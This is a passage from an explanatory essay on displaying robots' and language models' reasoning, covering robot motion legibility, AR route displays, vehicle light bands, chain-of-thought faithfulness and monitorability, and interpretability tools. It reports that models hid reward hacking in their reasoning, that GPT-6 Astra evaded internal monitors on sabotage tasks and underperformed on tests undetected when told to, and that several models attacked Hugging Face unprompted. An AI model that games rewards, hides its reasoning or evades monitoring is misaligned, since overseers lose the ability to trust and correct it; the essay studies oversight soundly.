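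Legible motion could also help people correct a robot. In shared autonomy, a robot helps a person carry out a goal that the robot has to guess. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's motion reveal its guess, and that the amount of control it takes over show how confident it is. A user who sees the arm move towards the wrong cup can object early. But *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have barely explored how legibility affects the corrections people give.

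The same mathematics can hide a robot's goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends it to deception, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers motion that is deliberately hard to read. An observer can't tell from the movement alone which of these the designer optimised for.

### Plans drawn over the room

A robot arm's movement can indicate which cup the arm will take, but it can't show a whole route in advance. An augmented-reality headset can show the route by overlaying images on the wearer's view of the room.

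Walker and colleagues tested this with a drone in 2018, in an experiment that Szafir (2019) describes in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*. Sixty people collected materials from workstations that the drone also used. The drone had priority, so people who could foresee its next stop lost less time to interruptions. Everyone wore a headset, but one group saw no images and had only the direction the drone was facing to go on. The other groups each saw one of four displays:

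- the planned route, with timers for the drone's arrival at each stop and its departure
- an arrow running ahead of the drone along its path
- a large eye in place of the drone, looking towards the next destination
- a small map of where the drone was

Compared with no images, the route, the arrow and the eye all significantly reduced the time lost. The map did not, probably because it showed the drone's current position and people needed to know where it would go next. The reported statistics imply that the choice of display accounted for about 48% of the variation in time lost, a large effect. Participants rated only the full route as significantly clearer than no images.

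In an interview that VRROOM reposted as *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, Szafir recalls two discarded designs for showing where a drone would fly. Virtual walls around its future path cluttered the view as they appeared and vanished, and a path drawn on the floor did not show the drone's height.

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), Rosen, Whitney and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether each of 14 robot arm motions would hit blocks on a table. With no display, participants watched the arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. With a mixed reality headset or an ordinary monitor, they saw the planned motion as a series of virtual arms while the real arm stayed still.

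| | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Time per judgement | Not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell colliding motions from safe ones, after allowing for any habit of answering "collision", so the headset's advantage means that people distinguished the two better. They also took 38% less time per judgement with the headset than with the monitor (the abstract's 62% is the share of the time that remained). They were not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display. Participants always did the task without a display first, so practice may explain part of the headset's lead over no display, but the researchers alternated the order of the headset and the monitor.

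Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four. Some reported that the virtual arm did not line up perfectly with the real one. The headset also drew virtual objects in front of real ones that should have hidden them, which is a problem when people must judge whether an arm will clear a block.

A projector can show a robot's plans on a floor or table without anyone wearing a headset. But Rosen and colleagues point out that objects block the light, the lighting needs to be controlled, and only a limited number of people can see the graphics in correct perspective. Phones are a cheaper option, though they occupy a hand. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that overlays a robot's destination, route and safety zone on the camera view. The 58 people who used it averaged 86.5% on questions about situation awareness. This figure doesn't show how much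 the app helped, because there is no score for people who answered without it.

All of these images show a plan that the robot may change. Rosen and colleagues' experiment didn't test such changes, because the arm's motions were preset. Changes are likely in a shared room, and the display can cause them. For example, if a worker steps aside to avoid the drawn route, the robot may replan around the worker. Shorter forecasts should go out of date less often but give less warning. A reasonable precaution would be to mark the part of the route that the robot might still revise, as some supervisory displays do with uncertain paths.

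### Lights and text on vehicles

Pedestrians usually judge a car's intentions from how it moves, and Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) note in *eHMI for All* that they generally succeed. A car that starts to slow down is harder to read, since it may be yielding or just approaching cautiously. External displays are meant to show which it is doing. A common design is a cyan light band that pulses slowly when the car is going to yield, and *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026) cites research in which the band conveyed this effectively.

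Colley and colleagues had 40 people encounter automated cars in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. When the cars had a light band, people in all three roles felt safer, trusted the cars more and reported less mental demand. The automated car yielded in every encounter, so the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

The results are less favourable when several cars have displays. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars. In some trials, cars in one lane yielded and cars in the other did not. Some cars displayed instructions, such as "Walk", and others displayed their own status, such as "Braking".

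| Cars with displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6 s (instructions), 8.9 s (status) |
| Far lane only | 9.1 s (instructions), 9.5 s (status) |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s |

A shorter wait can mean that people understood the situation sooner or that they checked less. The far-lane result is a reason to worry that they checked less, because displays on the far-lane cars shortened the wait even though the cars that pedestrians would meet first had none. The displays also drew people's eyes to the far lane. Of the time participants spent looking at cars before crossing, 17% went to the far lane when no car had a display, 27% when the far-lane cars showed instructions and 34% when they showed their status.

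Ye and colleagues counted pedestrians as misled if they spent less time looking at and waiting for the non-yielding cars than a threshold taken from comparable trials without the misleading signal. Pedestrians were misled mainly when a yielding car in the far lane displayed its message while the near-lane cars kept going. The message was accurate for that car, but pedestrians apparently thought it applied to the whole road.

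Instructions misled people more often than status messages did in these mixed situations, yet participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying. Status messages seem the better choice on roads with several lanes, although they take more effort to read. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which overly prescriptive messages could prompt people to cross before it was safe.

### Robots that put their plans into words

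Speech can convey a goal that neither a movement nor a drawn route makes clear, but it takes time to hear. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) has the robot mention its most informative actions first, much as a legible reach makes the revealing movement early. Participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. After hearing 20% of the plan, about two actions, they guessed the robot's goal correctly 85% of the time. To do as well, they needed to hear half the plan with one other ordering and almost all of it with another.

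Language models can phrase such explanations fluently and answer follow-up questions, but the explanations have to match the robot's plan. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines a language model with an ontology, a structured store of facts and relations that software can reason over. The ontology is meant to keep the explanations accurate, and the language model is meant to make them easy to follow. The paper leaves experiments on users' trust and collaboration for future work, so the system's effect on people's decisions is unknown. Earlier results give little reason to assume a benefit. The review *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that robots' explanations can fail to improve either understanding or decisions.

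Fluency may also lead people to overestimate the robot. In a Brown University experiment described in MIT Technology Review's *seeing the mind of a robot in augmented reality*, a robot asked questions such as "This one?" when a request was ambiguous. It finished the job about 25% faster and more accurately, but the 16 volunteers came to believe, wrongly, that it understood phrases like "to the left of".

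## Reasoning text as the source of a display

A display of a language model's reasoning is usually based only on the chain of thought, whereas a headset that shows a robot's route can use the robot's own plan. Nothing in how language models work guarantees that the chain of thought records what determined the answer. Some models leave out more than others, and how much of the text a designer receives depends on the developer.

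### The hint experiment

Researchers can find stated reasons that did not affect a model's answer by changing the fact that its reasoning trace names as decisive. This test misses influences that affected the answer but never appear in the trace, so researchers look for those by planting an influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues used this second method in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied it in 2025 to two models that write long chains of thought.

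The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option, or a line of fake metadata that contains the answer. Only cases where the answer moves to the hinted option count, because there the hint probably made the difference. The score is the share of those cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint:

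$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option with the hint acknowledged}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, 40 answers move to the hinted option, and 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, so the score is 25%. Some of the switches may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another try. If three answers moved to each of the two options that weren't hinted at, then about three of the 40 switches were probably due to chance too. Excluding them raises the score to about 27%.

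Anthropic's results were low for both models:

| Traces that acknowledged the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of hint, on average | 25% | 39% |
| Hints that involved unauthorised access to the answer | 41% | 19% |

The unfaithful traces were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When the researchers trained Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard maths and coding problems, faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

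In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. Choosing these answers is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they disclosed this in less than 2% of their traces. Many traces instead contained a false justification for the wrong answer. A diagram of such a trace would show an orderly argument but omit the real cause, so a reader could not find it even by checking every arrow.

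The 2025 percentages are out of date, and they were less reliable than they appeared. All thirty models tested later, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, still sometimes followed wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. All thirty were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one. Part of that gap probably arises because a model given the right answer can often find a sound argument for it, which makes it unclear whether the model needed the hint.

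The same tests failed to reproduce the R1 figures. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and it acknowledged them more often in its traces. One likely reason is the judge, a second language model that reads each trace and decides whether R1 acknowledged the hint. An older judge gave a score close to Anthropic's, while a newer one rated the same traces as much more faithful. The finding that traces often omit a real influence has held up better than any particular percentage.

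### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A trace can also misrepresent when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They split each trace into steps and, at each step, estimated from the model's internal activity whether it had already settled on the correct answer. They also checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. Their score is the share of steps at which the estimate and the text agree.

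In a ten-step trace, the internal signal might settle at step 3 while the text first gives the answer at step 9. The two would agree at steps 1 and 2, when neither has the answer, and at steps 9 and 10, when both do, so the score would be 40%.

The average across models and problem sets was 61.9%. Results varied much more with the problems than with the model, from 91% for one model on explicit logic puzzles to 4% for another on a planning task. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised while the text still showed deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, final-answer accuracy barely changed.

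This text may not all be a performance. People who already believe an answer may still work through it to check, and a check that confirms the answer would look the same in these data. Li and colleagues also report that the settled answer never changed during these steps, but this result is nearly circular because they had selected the steps for showing almost no change. The replacement test is better evidence. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest systems.

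In a live display, a progress panel that reads "comparing options" at step 7 may describe the text accurately even though the choice is already fixed. In that case, a user gains nothing by waiting for the comparison to finish before objecting.

### Incomplete traces can still reveal misconduct

Reasoning text can be useful for oversight even when it is incomplete. A supervisor who wants to know whether an agent is cheating needs only one incriminating sentence, so what the text omits may not matter. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect particular properties of a model's behaviour, such as an intent to cause harm.

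In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for monitoring AI reasoning text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text in small units called tokens and pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to store intermediate results in its text, which Korbak and colleagues describe as working memory. They expect the most dangerous behaviour to need sophisticated planning, and so to leave traces in the text.

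This argument also limits what the hint experiment can show. A hint supplies the answer, so the model can use it without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might have to mention its true reasoning.

A monitor is also more likely to catch a bad influence if it reads several decisions. If the trace reveals the influence in 25% of decisions, independently each time, a monitor that reads ten has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. At the 2% rate from the reward-hacking experiment, the chance is only 18%. Assuming independence is generous, because a model that has learned to omit something will tend to omit it every time.

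On the whole, the experimental evidence favours monitoring. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses three kinds of test. The first changes the model's situation, much as in the hint experiment, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the model's behaviour. The second uses problems with few possible routes to the answer and checks whether the monitor can tell from the trace which one the model took. The third checks whether the monitor can detect a property of the outcome, such as a deliberate flaw in a program. Monitors that read chains of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The paper rates most leading models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

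Investigators also relied on reasoning traces after several OpenAI models attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions to do so. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

Korbak and colleagues warned that this source of information is fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning text is an obvious danger. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the training process had access to the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the text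 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions became more common even as words associated with hacking became rarer. In a comparable run without access to the chain of thought, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If a developer trained a model on users' ratings of its displayed reasoning, the training would put similar pressure on the text. The reasoning might become more pleasant to read and less informative.

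### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a design change in OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would make it reveal less of its reasoning. The technique, recurrent depth, sends information through some of the model's layers several times before the model writes its next token. This lets a model do more work without writing anything down, and it saves computing power.

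The news drew severe criticism. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in Kahn's account worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

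Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He said the depth of computation in its leading models was within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a model from 2023. He agreed that monitoring might get harder, but for reasons independent of such design changes. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had also co-written the 2025 position paper.

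On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed from the company's own tests that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what its chain of thought contained and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

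According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length traces, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra also did far better than earlier models at solving competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, although it may have seen some of the problems in training.

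OpenAI weighs the decline in monitorability against its finding that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But fewer flags can mean better behaviour, less revealing text, or both. The monitors that OpenAI uses in practice see actions as well as reasoning, so better behaviour is a more plausible explanation than it would be if they read only the text. The result still can't be fully separated from the decline in monitorability.

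This also affects ordinary products, such as the personal agents called dots, which launched on GPT-6 Astra and could be shopping for the driver's insurance. Their traces may be adequate for many purposes, but a designer should not assume that a newer model provides a fuller record than an older one.

### Why the text may keep losing information

The dispute left open whether Astra's design or its general ability caused the decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied the causes through two indirect measures. The first is how much a model can do without a chain of thought, because a monitor can't read reasoning the model didn't write down. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text contains. A model with more control over this text could more easily leave out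 something incriminating.

Better pretraining increased what models could do without written reasoning. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers measure success by perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The finding is awkward because developers lower perplexity on purpose, and most improvements in language models depend on doing so. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the same link and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

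OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning. The critics of recurrent depth were therefore right that design can matter, though the finding doesn't show how much it mattered for Astra. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, could increase controllability, as could training on text written by other models.

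The result for reinforcement learning reverses an earlier finding. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that in two families of open models, control fell quickly with further training after pretraining. The company took this as good news for monitoring, but eight months later it expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they became more intelligent. Both measures are imperfect, as OpenAI says, because a model may still write out reasoning it could do without, and may have no tendency to censor its text even if it could.

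*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, which matters because a model can learn to satisfy a monitor by omitting things. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning text had become less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. It is not yet known whether the method would work at the scale of Astra, or whether its effects would survive the rest of a commercial training process.

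### Full traces, summaries and nothing

A display can use a model's reasoning trace only if it has access to it. Users could read the chain of thought of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek R1 can record the full trace. Recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models return a summary of their reasoning, and some products show only the answer.

Developers withhold the full text partly to stop competitors from copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A chain of thought is useful for this because it contains the method as well as the answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that extracted such reasoning by manipulating exchanges with the company's models, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of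 the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this.

In November OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which presents copying models as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since a copied model may acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. O'Shei (2026) summarises the main results in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact reasoning traces outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

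The comparison of student models supports withholding the exact wording of the reasoning from the general public. It is a weaker argument against detailed summaries, which were less useful to people copying the model and could still show users which assumptions it made.

Another safety argument for hiding the raw text is that developers will want any text customers can read to be polite, free of errors and consistent with company policy. Training the model to write that way could teach it to leave things out. OpenAI made this argument when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and the Gemini result gives it some support. However, a developer can hide the text and still grade it, so hiding it isn't enough to protect monitorability.

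Readability is a simpler reason. Raw traces are long and contain repetitions and abandoned attempts, and few drivers want to read several pages about courtesy cars. But a summary adds another point at which information can be lost. A summariser might drop the sentence about "social, domestic and pleasure" use, because nothing in the trace marks it as a mistake.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning text and need it to trace what went wrong in complex automated work. The text is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability.

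Developers can reply that they still read the full text themselves. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves software tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. This partly answers the objection, but developers are monitoring for misconduct, and the insurance agent's mistake was an innocent wrong assumption. Only the driver knows about the commute, so only the driver can catch the mistake. Outside researchers also had to judge the newest models on summaries in the later hint tests, so when a hint was missing, they couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out.

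According to O'Shei, one of OpenAI's new defences discards the protected reasoning that followed a message if a user or agent later edits that message. This stops people from changing the context and then asking the model to spell out its earlier reasoning. When someone corrects an early assumption in a shared plan, the model probably also loses the reasoning it had built on that plan. That can help when the reasoning rested on the mistake, but it can also discard work that the correction didn't affect.

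### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't give users a right to see a chain of thought. Its most relevant articles cover "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that explain the system's capabilities, limits and arrangements for human oversight.

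Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for a tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A screen that showed excellent reasoning would not comply if it gave people no way to intervene. A visible trace would also fail to comply if it regularly led people to misinterpret the output.

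Both articles were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If that delay is in force, neither article applies yet; otherwise both have applied as originally scheduled. A narrower transparency rule in Article 50 took effect in August 2026 and requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An agent that shops for car insurance would probably face only this rule, because the high-risk list covers life and health insurance but not car insurance.

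The 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report how far their models can be monitored. Constantin writes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models turns this into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises these models. The regulator gets information about the model in general, but users get no more information about a particular answer.

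## Displays built from a model's internal activity

Whatever determines a model's answer must be part of the computation that produces it, even though the model's written reasoning can omit it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have therefore built displays from that computation. In principle, these displays could show an influence that never appears in the chain of thought. Building them requires access to the numbers inside the model. A developer has this access to its own model, and anyone can record the numbers from an open model, but a company that builds a shopping agent on another company's closed model usually gets only text.

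### Activations and features

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons (small computing units), so they spread each concept over many neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

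Researchers look for features, which are patterns across many of the numbers inside a model that correspond to something recognisable. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read passages of text that activate it. If those passages mention "Houston", "the Alamo" and "Lone Star State", "Texas" is a reasonable label. But the label is an interpretation, and an active feature may have had no effect on the model's answer.

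### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic produces one from a prompt and the token that the model produced next.

The researchers first train a replacement model, in which features replace the original model's neurons. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. When the researchers study a single prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's. The output then matches exactly, but the corrections appear in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, which control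 how information moves between tokens.

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the weight of the connection. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.8 from error nodes. Half of its input then comes from "Texas", and a fifth has no explanation.

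Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. In the paper's introductory example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence, with no intermediate step.

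The researchers examined the active features, labelled them and grouped related ones. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". The full graph also contains a shortcut that works alongside the two-step route.

This describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing groups of features in the original model. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

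In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model output "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

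Some of the other agreement between graph and model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method of intervention guarantees that certain features respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, but even these don't always match the graph exactly. In a graph of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

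### What a person sees in Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a website where people can explore the internals of open models without installing anything. Anthropic released code for making attribution graphs in May 2025, and Neuronpedia provides a front end for it. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the code computes the graph, displays it in a browser and lets users change the value of a feature to see how the output changes.

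The screen shows a dense network of nodes connecting the prompt to the output. Hovering over or clicking a node shows details, such as passages that activate its feature and the tokens that feature makes more or less likely. A user follows the strongest connections, selects the nodes that seem important and gathers them into labelled groups. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the interface takes some time to learn.

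People labeled and grouped the features in the Dallas and Texas diagram by hand. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough for all the groups they needed, partly because the right group depends on the prompt. When their test model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three separate features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers combined them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the group for Jordan and other celebrities included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to celebrities.

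These choices are defensible, but the diagram then mixes measurement with an author's judgement, and a second researcher could draw different boxes from the same graph. Because of the manual work involved, such diagrams also can't yet serve as a live display for someone buying insurance.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method copies attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can show what information moved between two tokens but not why the model moved it.

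Several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations reviewed the method. They report that error nodes are often so common that they block the important paths. They also stress that a graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A reassuring graph of one decision therefore gives overseers little information about the next.

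### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short passages of text, which take less skill to read than an attribution graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation match the original.

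The score is the share of variance explained:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{average squared error of guessing the mean activation}}$$

If guessing the mean every time gives an error of 0.50 and rebuilding from the text gives 0.15, the score is 0.70. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

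This score doesn't directly reward text for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code, with wording that carried information a human reader would miss. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

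Researchers can also use the descriptions to predict what a change to the model will do. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new line often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time and some results were garbled.

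The main failure is confabulation, where the text includes invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Descriptions were more often right about general themes than about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

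Readers can check a verbalizer's claim about the input against the input itself, but they can't use it to check a claim that the model suspects a trick, which is the kind of claim that matters most for oversight. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and confirming any important finding by another method.

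The volume of text is also a problem. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one activation for each token of a 2,000-token reasoning trace would produce about a million tokens. Someone would have to select or summarise the descriptions, and either step could leave out an important one.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single words, which is much quicker to read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) designed it to find the words an activation makes a model more likely to output, immediately or later.

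The method measures how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Because the effect depends on the context, the researchers average it over many positions in a thousand prompts. Suppose raising one number in the activation by 1 raises the score for "orange" by 2 in one prompt, by 1 in another and not at all in a third. The average effect is 1, so if that number is 3 in a new activation, it adds 3 to the score for "orange".

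For layer ℓ, the averages form a matrix *J<sub>ℓ</sub>*, and the readout of an activation *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix the model uses to convert its final layer into token scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Sorting the shares gives a ranked list of words. The researchers' viewer has a table of the top word at every token and layer, and users can pin a word to see where it rises and falls.

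In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readouts included "arithmetic" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and then "seven". None of this appeared in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readouts just before the answer, and when they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

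The researchers call the patterns that the lens finds a "global workspace", after a neuroscience theory about how the brain makes some information available to many processes at once. This workspace is inside the model, so users can't open it or leave notes in it as they could in a shared workspace. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using these patterns, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

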